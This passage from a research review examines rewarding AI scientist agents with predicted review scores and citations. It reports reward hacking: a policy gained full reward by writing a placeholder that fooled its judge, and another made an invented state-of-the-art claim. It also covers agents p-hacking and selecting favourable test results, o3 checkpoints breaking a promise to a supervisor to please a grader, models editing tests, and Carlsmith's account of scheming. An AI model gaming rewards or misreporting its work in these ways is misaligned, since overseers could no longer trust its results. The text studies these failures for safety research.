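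A known measure of success also helps. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of their tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as a good result. The models' efficiency relative to human experts fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experiment measured research performance, not forecasts. Still, an agent that doesn't know the measure cannot forecast its value, and many scientific questions have no agreed measure.

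Simple effects are easier to predict than effects that depend on circumstances. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, such as a message changing people's opinions, but only 47% of the interactions, such as the message working better on one group than another. It also produced significant effects in 71.6% of cases where the original study had found none. GPT-4 was therefore least reliable at predicting when an effect will disappear, which scientists often need to know.

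Existing tests include few novel ideas, which have the fewest similar experiments to learn from. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in their benchmark. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found no new components either. The accuracy measured on TasteVal therefore applies to variations on known methods, and it may be much lower for an idea with no close precedent.

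## Experiments that trained models on predicted reviews and citations

Reviews and citations arrive much later than the results of most machine-learning experiments, but researchers have already trained models on forecasts of them. A 2024 project used predicted review scores as the reward, and two 2026 projects used predicted citations. Another 2026 project rewarded ideas for matching accepted papers, not for a forecast, but one of its training runs failed in a way that could also affect other rewards from language models.

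### CycleResearcher

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained two models. The policy, CycleResearcher, writes machine-learning papers, and the reward model, CycleReviewer, predicts review scores.

CycleReviewer is a version of Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It writes several reviews of a paper, ordered from harshest to most favourable, and then writes a decision in the role of a senior reviewer. The reward is the average of the reviews' overall scores, which are on a scale from 1 to 10.

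On test papers from the same conference, CycleReviewer predicted 74.2% of decisions correctly, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers, whose scores had helped determine those decisions. Its scores differed from the average of the other reviewers by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer, which is a 21% reduction, although the abstract gives 26.89%. This advantage is partly due to averaging several simulated scores, since their mean varies less than one person's score.

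Weng and colleagues first trained CycleResearcher to imitate 12,696 papers accepted at leading conferences. The model received a paper's reference list with the abstracts of the cited works, then wrote an outline followed by the text. They trained versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters.

The reward training used the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers. The policy wrote three papers from each list it was given, and CycleReviewer scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring papers from each list formed a preference pair. After each round of training, the updated policy wrote new papers for the next round.

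The training method, SimPO (simple preference optimisation), makes the preferred paper more likely relative to the other one. For a paper *y* with |*y*| tokens (words or parts of words) written from references *x*, it calculates

*s*(*y*) = (β / |*y*|) log π(*y*|*x*)

which is the average log-probability per token multiplied by a constant β. Dividing by the length prevents long papers from counting as unlikely just because they contain more tokens. If *y*⁺ is the preferred paper and *y*⁻ the other one, training minimises the loss

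−log σ(*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻) − γ) − λ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), γ is the margin by which the preferred paper should lead, and λ sets the weight of the last term.

For example, suppose β = 10, γ = 0.5, and the average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the preferred paper and −1.1 for the other. The difference in *s* is 1, and the part of the loss that compares the papers is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. If training lowers the other paper's average to −1.3, this part falls to 0.08, even though the preferred paper is no more likely than before. The last term of the loss corrects for this by directly rewarding a higher probability for the preferred paper. When Weng and colleagues removed it, the policy produced repetitive text with serious errors.

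SimPO ignores the size of the gap between review scores, so a pair with scores of 5.4 and 5.3 counts as much as one with 6.5 and 4. CycleReviewer will also score the worse paper higher in some pairs. If its scores have a correlation of 0.45 with true quality among papers written from the same references, the preferred paper would be the better one in about 72% of pairs, under the normal model used earlier for best-of-*n* selection.

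CycleReviewer then scored the results:

| Papers | Average score | Simulated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | not applicable |
| CycleResearcher (12 billion parameters) | 5.36 | 35% |
| Preprints by human researchers | 5.24 | 30% |
| CycleResearcher (12 billion) before reward training | 5.12 | 30% |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

Reward training added 0.24 points, after training the policy to imitate accepted papers had already brought its score close to that of the preprints. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 5.38 and the largest scored 5.15. During reward training, Weng and colleagues cut off the larger models' papers after 10,000 tokens and the smallest model's after 18,000, which may help explain why the larger models did no better.

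These scores come from CycleReviewer, which also supplied the training reward. They show that training raised CycleReviewer's scores, as intended, but not that the papers improved.

### Invented results and human reviewers

Weng and colleagues state openly that, to save time, they had CycleResearcher invent the experimental results in its training papers instead of running the experiments. The policy could therefore raise its reward by describing a more convincing result, but not by proposing a method that would do better in a real test.

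Three experts in natural language processing each reviewed ten papers from CycleResearcher and ten from The AI Scientist, following ICLR's guidelines. They gave CycleResearcher's papers an average score of 4.8 and The AI Scientist's 3.6. Human reviewers had given ICLR 2024 submissions an average of 5.5, and accepted papers 6.4.

The experts saw only papers that CycleReviewer had picked as the best of 100. CycleReviewer gave these papers an average score of 7.02, far above the 5.69 it gave accepted papers and about 2.2 points above the experts' scores. The gap was only 0.7 points (4.31 against 3.6) for The AI Scientist's papers, which were neither selected by CycleReviewer nor written by a model trained on its scores. The samples are small, but the larger gap for the selected papers is what one would expect from the winner's curse and over-optimisation.

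The comparison with The AI Scientist also favours CycleResearcher, which invents its results and so can always report a success. The experts did not review any papers that CycleResearcher wrote before the reward training, so their ratings do not show whether the training helped.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might exploit weaknesses in CycleReviewer, for example by repeating superficial patterns that score well. They propose updating both models together in future work. That would help only if the reviewer also received new evidence about which papers were good.

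### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used their citation predictor, Scientific Judge, to train a policy, Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025, the policy proposes a follow-up idea with high potential impact, written as a new title and abstract. In one example, the 2025 paper was about whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what it could already do. The policy proposed a bonus for promising lines of reasoning that the original model would rarely produce.

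Scientific Judge compares two papers and does not score them individually, so Tong and colleagues ran a small tournament for each task. The policy wrote a group of *G* ideas, and the judge compared every pair. The reward for idea *i* was its share of wins:

*r*ᵢ = (1 / (*G* − 1)) × (number of other ideas that *i* beats)

With four ideas there are six comparisons. Suppose they come out as follows:

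| Idea | Beats | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3/3 = 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 = 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0/3 = 0.00 | −1.34 |

The last column is the reward minus the group's average of 0.5, divided by the group's standard deviation of 0.37. If the judge had mistakenly preferred D to A, A and B would each have received 0.67, and C and D would each have received 0.33.

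A tournament avoids the problem of automated reviewers that give every paper the same score. But each comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. Even in a group of four bad ideas, one still gets an above-average reward. A developer therefore needs a separate test to see whether training is working.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from six for four ideas to 28 for eight. The reward came from the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, which was right on 77.3% of the wide-gap test pairs.

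Tong and colleagues trained policies with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025. To evaluate each policy, they gave it and its untrained version the same 200 papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then voted on which version's idea had higher potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of these comparisons and the smaller one won 76.5%. On 200 papers published after the training period, the larger policy won 83.0% and the smaller one 76.0%.

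To see how much the citation data contributed, Tong and colleagues also trained policies with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the language model from which they had built Scientific Judge.

| Judge used for the reward | Wins against untrained policy, January–July papers | Wins, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training (expected) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
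| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Most of the gain came without any citation data. On the earlier papers, the untrained judge produced 23 of the 31.5 percentage points above an even split. Citation training added the other 8.5 points, or 17 ideas out of 200, and it added 12.5 points on the later papers. These gains suggest that Scientific Judge was a better reward than the untrained judge, at least according to the three models that voted.

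A less encouraging possible explanation for the larger gain from the untrained judge is that language models rate the same kinds of ideas as high-impact. Training against one model could then produce ideas that others also rate highly, which would not show that researchers will cite them.

Tong and colleagues also compared ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter policy, Scientific Thinker, with those of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The policy's average win rate was 54.2%, up from 30.3% before training. The three large models were again the judges, so each voted on comparisons that included its own ideas. If models favour their own writing, this would have lowered Scientific Thinker's win rate.

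Tong and colleagues list the reliance on language-model judges as a limitation and note that nobody has tested the proposed ideas in experiments.

### Training on predicted citation levels

Kale and colleagues trained their idea generator using the output of their five-level citation predictor as the reward. The reward rises in equal steps from 0 for "very low" to 5 for "very high", so an idea rated "medium" receives 2.5.

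The policy was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It first learned to reproduce the ideas in about 35,000 published papers when given their research goals. The citation predictor had not trained on any of these papers, which reduced the risk that the policy could exploit ideas the predictor had memorised. The policy then trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, writing four ideas for each goal.

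If the predictor rates three ideas "medium" and one "high", the rewards are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.75, and the advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last. The advantages would be the same if the first three were rated "very low" and the last "very high", because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The predictor might mainly judge the research goal, which all four ideas share, so their scores could tie and leave the policy nothing to learn from. Kale and colleagues tested how well the goal predicts the citation level, using simple models based on word frequencies. The best of these reached a rank correlation of 0.506 with the goal alone and only 0.547 with the idea added. The full predictor reached 0.756, but they did not report how well it would do if given only the goal.

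To evaluate the policy, Kale and colleagues generated ideas for 7,472 new goals. They gave three OpenAI models each goal, the original paper's idea and citation level, and the generated idea. They instructed the models to judge whether the generated idea was likely to contribute at least as much as the original, and to answer no if this was unclear.

| Judge | Original model | After imitation | After reward training |
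|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three judges preferred the ideas generated after reward training, but they disagreed widely about how many were impactful. GPT-4.1 rated about four in five as impactful. GPT-5.1, the strictest judge, rated only 19.9% as impactful, though this was still a large relative improvement from 3.5% before training. Because GPT-4.1 was lenient and GPT-5.1 was strict, GPT-4o usually decided the majority vote, so the majority-vote figure of 51.66% mostly reflects GPT-4o's standard.

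The ranking is therefore better supported than the claim that half the ideas are impactful. Imitating real papers also lowered the majority's approval from 30.66% to 26.61%, which is odd. Copying published research should not make ideas worse on average, unless a small model imitates it badly or the judges respond to qualities other than those of real research.

Kale and colleagues also calculated a score that gives more weight to success on goals from highly cited papers, but their published values do not fit their formula. They report an average score of 0.76. The formula would give at least 0.92 even if all 3,860 successful ideas had been for the goals with the lowest citation levels. The unweighted percentages are therefore safer to use.

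### The face anti-spoofing example

Kale and colleagues describe the ideas generated after reward training as more specific, with clearer components and more detail about how to build the system. One of their examples also shows a less welcome change. The goal was to use colour, infrared and depth images to detect attempts to fool a face-recognition system. The trained policy proposed a system called MAViT, with separate components for each type of image and two additional training tasks.

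It also wrote that the method would let MAViT "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled examples than usual. Nobody had built or tested MAViT. The instructions had prohibited discussion of results and specifically banned the phrase "state-of-the-art". The original model's idea for the same goal contained no such claim.

Kale and colleagues present this idea as a success and attribute its high rating to its detailed design, without mentioning the false claim. One example cannot show that reward training caused the claim, since the policy had also learned to imitate descriptions of published papers. But neither the predictor nor the judges had experimental results to check the claim against.

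### Debate as Reward

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) instead rewarded a model for proposing the same methods as accepted papers. It used roughly the top half, by review score, of the papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote a research question that didn't reveal the solution. The policy, a compressed 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, then proposed a solution. A judge built from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's main method and 0 otherwise.

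This reward measures similarity to one successful paper. A better solution that differs from the paper's receives zero reward, so the policy learns to rediscover accepted methods. Salimi and colleagues chose this approach because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. They trained on 2,476 questions, with eight ideas per question and without a KL penalty, using a version of GRPO that avoids favouring long answers.

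In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training questions), then rose sharply to almost 1 by the eleventh. The policy had stopped proposing ideas and instead wrote a placeholder such as "... your answer here ...".

The placeholder received full reward because the judge could see both the research question and the abstract of the accepted paper. The judge filled in an idea based on the abstract instead of marking the answer as missing, then compared that idea with the abstract and found a close match. Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading outputs that had received a reward of 1; the reward curve alone would have suggested a very successful run.

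Salimi and colleagues had seen other ways of gaining undeserved rewards, including very long answers and vague ones that could match almost anything. To find a better judge, they collected 177 examples from several training runs, some of which contained these tricks. Seven experts labelled whether each idea matched its paper. The team then tested more than 50 prompts and several designs on these examples.

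| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One language-model call | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Several steps modelled on peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Precision is the share of rewarded ideas that the experts also considered matches. Recall is the share of real matches that received a reward. In the final design, two copies of GPT-OSS-120B analyse the idea and challenge each other's conclusions, and a third decides. The two analysts are also instructed to end the discussion if they find a placeholder, and not to write an idea themselves.

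The repaired judge gave no false rewards on the test examples, but it missed 70% of the real matches. Salimi and colleagues accepted the missed matches because they only slow learning, while a false reward can teach the policy to exploit the judge.

The perfect precision is based on few cases. The published accuracy of 78% and recall of 30% imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were matches and that the judge rewarded about 17 of them. A judge with a true precision of 84% would still get all 17 rewards right about 5% of the time. Salimi and colleagues also chose the final design using the same examples, which makes its result look better than it would on new ones.

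False rewards matter more when real matches are rare. Suppose 2% of the policy's ideas match their papers. With a recall of 30%, the judge correctly rewards 0.6% of all ideas. If it also rewards 1% of the ideas that don't match, 62% of all rewards will be false. At that 1% error rate, a test with 121 non-matching ideas would show no false rewards about 30% of the time. Developers would therefore need to read highly rewarded outputs during training, especially since a policy may find tricks that the test examples do not contain.

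Salimi and colleagues also asked experts to rate ideas for 30 unsolved research questions from doctoral students. The experts did not know which system had produced each idea. On a scale of 1 to 5, the trained model scored 3.43 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the original model. It scored slightly lower than the original model on feasibility, at 3.13 against 3.29, although Salimi and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method also beat the other systems on feasibility.

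The experts' ratings are encouraging evidence, but training was not the only difference between the two models. The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it considered most novel, while the original model wrote only one. In a separate test on ICLR questions, scored by a language-model judge, training alone raised novelty from 3.77 to 4.14, and choosing from ten ideas raised it to 4.28. Some of the improvement in the experts' novelty ratings may likewise have come from selection.

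### Judges and real outcomes

Language models did most of the judging in all four projects:

| Project | Source of the reward | Main judge of the results | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | CycleReviewer | CycleReviewer | best of 100 papers |
| Tong and colleagues | Scientific Judge | GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Gemini 3 Pro | none |
| Kale and colleagues | citation-level predictor | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | none |
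| Salimi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5 72B | best of ten ideas |

The evaluation of CycleResearcher is the most circular because the same model supplied the reward and the final scores. The other three projects used different models for the two roles, so a trick that raises the reward is less likely to raise the final scores. Using different models does not protect against biases that language models share, such as favoring detailed technical descriptions. In the HindSight study, ideas that a language model rated higher for impact tended to be less similar to later successful papers.

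The human ratings are inconclusive because neither set compares outputs from before and after training under the same conditions. Goel and colleagues made that comparison for their rubric-trained model, so it is practical at least for research plans.

None of the four projects followed its papers or ideas to a real conference decision, citation count or replication. A direct test would be expensive. If reward training raised the chance of acceptance from 30% to 40%, researchers would need to submit about 360 papers from the trained model and 360 from the original to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and every paper would need real experiments.

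In a smaller test, reviewers could score papers from both versions without knowing which was which, since scores give more information than a yes/no decision. Researchers could also carry out a random sample of ideas from each version, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang did when they compared human and AI ideas. For machine-learning ideas with short experiments, that test might take days instead of years.

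## What an agent would learn from such rewards

Using forecasts as rewards could give an agent new habits, such as writing confident abstracts. It could also shape the agent's goals, meaning the results it works towards even in unfamiliar situations. Habits show in the agent's papers. Goals are harder to study, because two agents with different goals can write identical papers if both goals favour the same choices.

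### How a habit spreads

A habit spreads when papers that show it receive higher rewards than other papers, even if the habit is not the reason. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let *z* measure a trait of an output, and let *w* be the factor by which a training step multiplies the output's probability. Since probabilities still have to sum to 1, *w* averages 1, and

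change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w* Δ*z*]

The covariance measures the effect of selection. The last term measures changes in a given output's trait. It is zero for any habit visible in the text, because the same text always has the same traits.

Suppose 40% of an agent's papers have a promotional abstract, and the average forecast is 0.55 for these papers, 0.50 for the rest and 0.52 overall. If each training step multiplies a paper's probability by *w*, which is 1 plus the paper's forecast minus the overall average, promotional papers become 1.03 times as likely in the first step, and their share rises from 40% to 41.2%. If the gap in forecasts persists, their share reaches about 89% after 50 steps. This would happen even if the promotional tone had no effect on the forecast, since it might just be more common in papers with better experiments.

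*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a model's internal features while GRPO trained the model on school mathematics problems. The experiment updated only the layers after the one that produced the features, to isolate selection. Over 20 steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature increased or decreased, though the size of the change varied. Before training an AI scientist agent, a developer could similarly check which traits of the agent's first papers correlate with the forecast.

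### What each forecast favours

The accuracy tests of outcome predictors suggest which habits each kind of forecast would encourage:

| Forecast | Likely habit | Evidence from existing predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | clear writing and strong claimed results | in finance, ratings of exposition predicted publication but ratings of originality did not |
| Citations | choosing growing topics | a topic's past citations predicted its later growth |
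| Replication | safe claims and low p-values | findings with p ≤ 0.005 replicated far more often |

An agent can easily make strong claims if it can invent its results, as CycleResearcher did. Running real experiments removes that option, but the agent can still choose which experiments to report.

Rewarding predicted replication would favour safe claims even if the forecasts were perfect. Suppose an agent can test a bold idea with a 40% chance of replicating or repeat a familiar finding with a 95% chance. If the bold idea would be ten times as valuable when true, its expected value is 4, compared with 0.95 for the familiar finding, yet the familiar finding would earn the higher reward. Multiplying the forecast by the claim's importance would fix this, but automated reviewers judge importance poorly.

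### Selecting results after the experiment

Some research agents select favourable results without being trained on forecasts. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. Each system uses an internal score to decide which experiments to report.

The researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test results so that the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result. A sound method would choose the same experiment both times, because the test set is meant for one final check. Both systems' internal scores instead favoured strong test results, even when the training or validation results were weak.

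Selecting the method with the highest measured score can make a useless idea look like an improvement. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that are all 70% accurate on a test of 1,000 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear, on average, about 2.7 points better than it is.

Luo and colleagues also had the systems choose four benchmarks from a list of 20. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. Both systems sometimes used a smaller or invented dataset without disclosing this in their papers. Neither trained on test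 data or deliberately reported only the more favorable of two measures.

Later studies show that this behaviour depends heavily on the situation. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), frontier agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned beliefs to agents before they analysed data. After exploring the options, the agents tended to choose final analyses that supported those beliefs, and many of their reports passed a methodological review.

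Users who want positive results can also influence how an agent analyses data. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days. A higher reward for positive results would encourage such techniques throughout training.

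An agent's conclusions can also change more than its analysis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents to choose the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both increases could be due to chance. Yet the first agent reversed its overall verdict on the hypothesis. A predictor that reads only the abstract would see the new verdict but not the estimates behind it.

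*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the model calls and code from two research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with marketable claims and abandoned them for negative findings, although seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. A reward based on predicted acceptance would probably have taught the agents to stay within the limit, but it might also have taught them to keep the marketable claims.

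*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected, but notes that nobody has measured how often agents report real results selectively and how often they invent them. Training could make selective reporting more common even in an agent that usually avoids it, because the Price equation requires only that behaviour varies and that reward differs with it.

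### A narrower range of ideas

Even rewards that come from real experiments can reduce the variety of an agent's ideas. In the study by Si and colleagues, two simple ideas came to dominate. One replaced a normalisation layer with another type, and the other averaged the model's weights over the course of training. Si and colleagues made preliminary efforts to counter the narrowing, including penalising similar ideas and showing the policy its earlier attempts.

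A shared predictor could narrow the range of ideas a whole field pursues. Suppose ten developers each use a predictor to choose one of the same 100 equally good ideas. They will choose 9.6 different ideas on average if their predictors make independent errors, but only one if they all use the same predictor. With different language models as predictors, the number would fall in between because the models share many of their errors, as the high agreement among AI reviewers suggests.

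### Three goals with almost the same reward

An agent that writes successful papers might be pursuing good research, a high score from the predictor, or the later outcome, such as citations. All three goals usually call for sound experiments and clear writing. The agent is rewarded when the episode ends, before anyone can cite the paper, so the goals earn different rewards only if they lead the agent to write different papers.

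Here is an imaginary choice between three papers:

| Paper | Quality (out of 10) | Predicted citations | Actual citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful study of a neglected topic | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Average study in a style the predictor overrates | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| Average study with a memorable name | 5 | 25 | 60 |

An agent that wants to do good research writes the careful study, one that wants citations writes the study with the memorable name, and one that wants a high score writes the study that the predictor overrates. Training rewards the overrated study most. If the predictor were perfect, the study with the memorable name would score highest, and the careful study would still earn less reward.

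GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so when an agent's attempts are almost equally good, even small errors by the predictor may determine which one training reinforces.

The goal an agent learns may also depend on what stands out during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 task sequences and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how goals carry over to new situations. If an AI scientist agent sees its forecast after every draft, the forecast is a salient target. Hiding it might make the agent less likely to seek high scores, although the agent could still infer what raises the forecast.

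### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Long-term goals are a particular concern in AI safety because an agent may cooperate during training in order to pursue them later. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, defines scheming as performing well in training to gain power afterwards. Scheming requires a "beyond-episode" goal, which concerns events after the training episode ends.

Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit of work, such as writing one paper. The incentivised episode is the period over which training rewards or penalises an action's consequences. If the predictor is fixed, the incentivised episode ends when the predictor scores the paper, and later citations don't affect the reward.

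Rewarding an agent for the citations a paper actually receives over five years would extend the incentivised episode to five years. Training could then reinforce anything that raised the count during that time, including pressuring other researchers to cite the paper. Besides being faster, rewarding the agent for a forecast avoids this direct incentive.

An agent could still develop long-term goals, in either of two ways that Carlsmith describes. In the first, the goal arises independently of any plan to do well in training. An agent that spends thousands of episodes thinking about what researchers will cite in five years might come to want those citations, since its goal need not have the same time limit as its reward. In the second, training produces a long-term goal because it gives the agent a reason to score well. An agent that wanted its ideas to dominate a field, for example, could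 seek high forecasts so that its developers would keep it and give it more resources.

Training does discourage long-term goals when pursuing them lowers the forecast. For example, an agent would lose reward if it wrote the study with the memorable name, because it would be giving up predicted citations for actual ones. Developers could deliberately set up such choices to train the agent to ignore the later outcome. But a scheming agent that recognised the test would choose what the developers wanted and keep its goal.

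Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a discussion of the post *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argued that a system designed to have only short-term desires might accidentally acquire long-term ones too. Another agreed that this was possible but objected that the argument didn't support "this is doomed". No experiment has settled the question for AI scientist agents.

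### Evidence that models attend to their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* provides more direct evidence about score-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and the developers another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

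The contrast is necessary because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing. If *R*₁ is the share of answers in a given style when the grader prefers it, and *R*₂ is the share when the developers prefer it, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = log(*R* / (1 − *R*)).

A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader.

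Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

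They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then giving it a coding task that required the tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task, but 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. On the log-odds scale, the difference between the two rates was about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

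Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, one model's average shift towards the grader's preferred loop style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's rose from 2 to 15.

These results are a reason for concern about predicted-outcome rewards, because an outcome predictor is also a grader. An AI scientist agent would know a lot about peer review and citations, and it might learn that the predictor overlooks missing experiments. But Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks and studied only one long training run, and they caution that the results could differ for complex work such as automated AI research.

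*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller experiment done as part of a training course, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no increase in reward-seeking. This suggests that the o3 result does not apply to every training run, but it does not refute that result, because the models and their training differed. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of documents can hide a real effect.

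The same test would work on an AI scientist agent. A developer could teach one copy that the outcome predictor gives higher scores to papers that omit failed experiments, while the developer wants failures reported, and teach another copy the reverse. The developer could then compare how often the two copies report failures, before and after reward training, to see whether the training made the agent more inclined to do what the predictor scores highly.

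### Varied training favours general strategies

Reward-seeking could become common because it works on many kinds of tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In a toy model from the post *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it was very rare at first.

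Suppose that reward-seeking starts 10,000 times rarer than a habit that works on only one kind of task, and that each training step where a strategy earns a reward multiplies its odds by 1.05. Reward-seeking earns a reward at every step, but the narrow habit earns one only at steps on its own kind of task.

If 200 steps are split evenly between two kinds of task, reward-seeking benefits from 100 more steps than the narrow habit does. This multiplies its odds relative to the habit by about 130, but it is still 76 times rarer. If the same 200 steps are split among 20 kinds of task, reward-seeking benefits from 190 more steps than the habit, which multiplies its relative odds by about 10,600, and it becomes more common than the habit.

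An agent trained on forecasts in biology, economics and machine learning might learn to work out what the predictor rewards, while one trained on a single topic might learn only a few phrases that raise its reward. But doing good research is also a strategy that works across fields, so varied training alone does not favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when the predictor rewards something other than good research.

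Goals other than reward-seeking also fit the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a larger family of motivations that all score well in training, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Rewarding foresight one step at a time

*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. With a discount factor γ, the credit for an action at step *t* is

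*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces this sum with

*r*ᴵₜ + *r*ᴬₜ

where *r*ᴵₜ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬₜ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can take the future into account, but rewards from later steps do not flow back to earlier actions.

Suppose an agent first chooses a benchmark and then writes a paper about its results. The paper's final forecast is 0.9 with an easy benchmark and 0.6 with a representative one. Ordinary training reinforces choosing the easy benchmark because it led to a higher forecast. With MONA, the overseer judges the choice when the agent makes it. If the overseer rates the easy benchmark 0.3 and the representative one 0.7, the agent learns to choose the representative one, regardless of the paper's later forecast.

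MONA therefore makes it harder for an agent to learn a series of innocent-looking steps that together exploit the reward. The agent can still exploit the overseer within one step, though *MONA* argues that single-step exploits are easier to deal with. The agent also misses good long-term plans whose value the overseer fails to recognise, which may be a serious loss in research.

A predicted-outcome reward resembles the overseer's approval in MONA because both estimate future value without waiting to observe it. But a predicted-outcome reward usually scores the whole paper and reinforces every step that led to it. To use MONA, a developer would need a judge that scores each research decision and a way to keep the final paper's score from influencing earlier steps. The judge might still prefer fashionable topics, since limiting how far ahead the agent plans does not correct the judge's forecasts.

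### Forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict

So far, the forecast has affected only the agent. If people see it, or if it determines which papers a developer publicises, it can also affect the outcome. Suppose a paper would get 20 citations without any forecast, and every predicted citation brings in another half a citation by attracting attention. With a forecast *f*, the paper receives

20 + 0.5*f*

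citations. A forecast of 40 produces exactly 40 citations and looks perfect, although the paper would have received only half as many without it. If the forecast had been 10, the same paper would have received 25.

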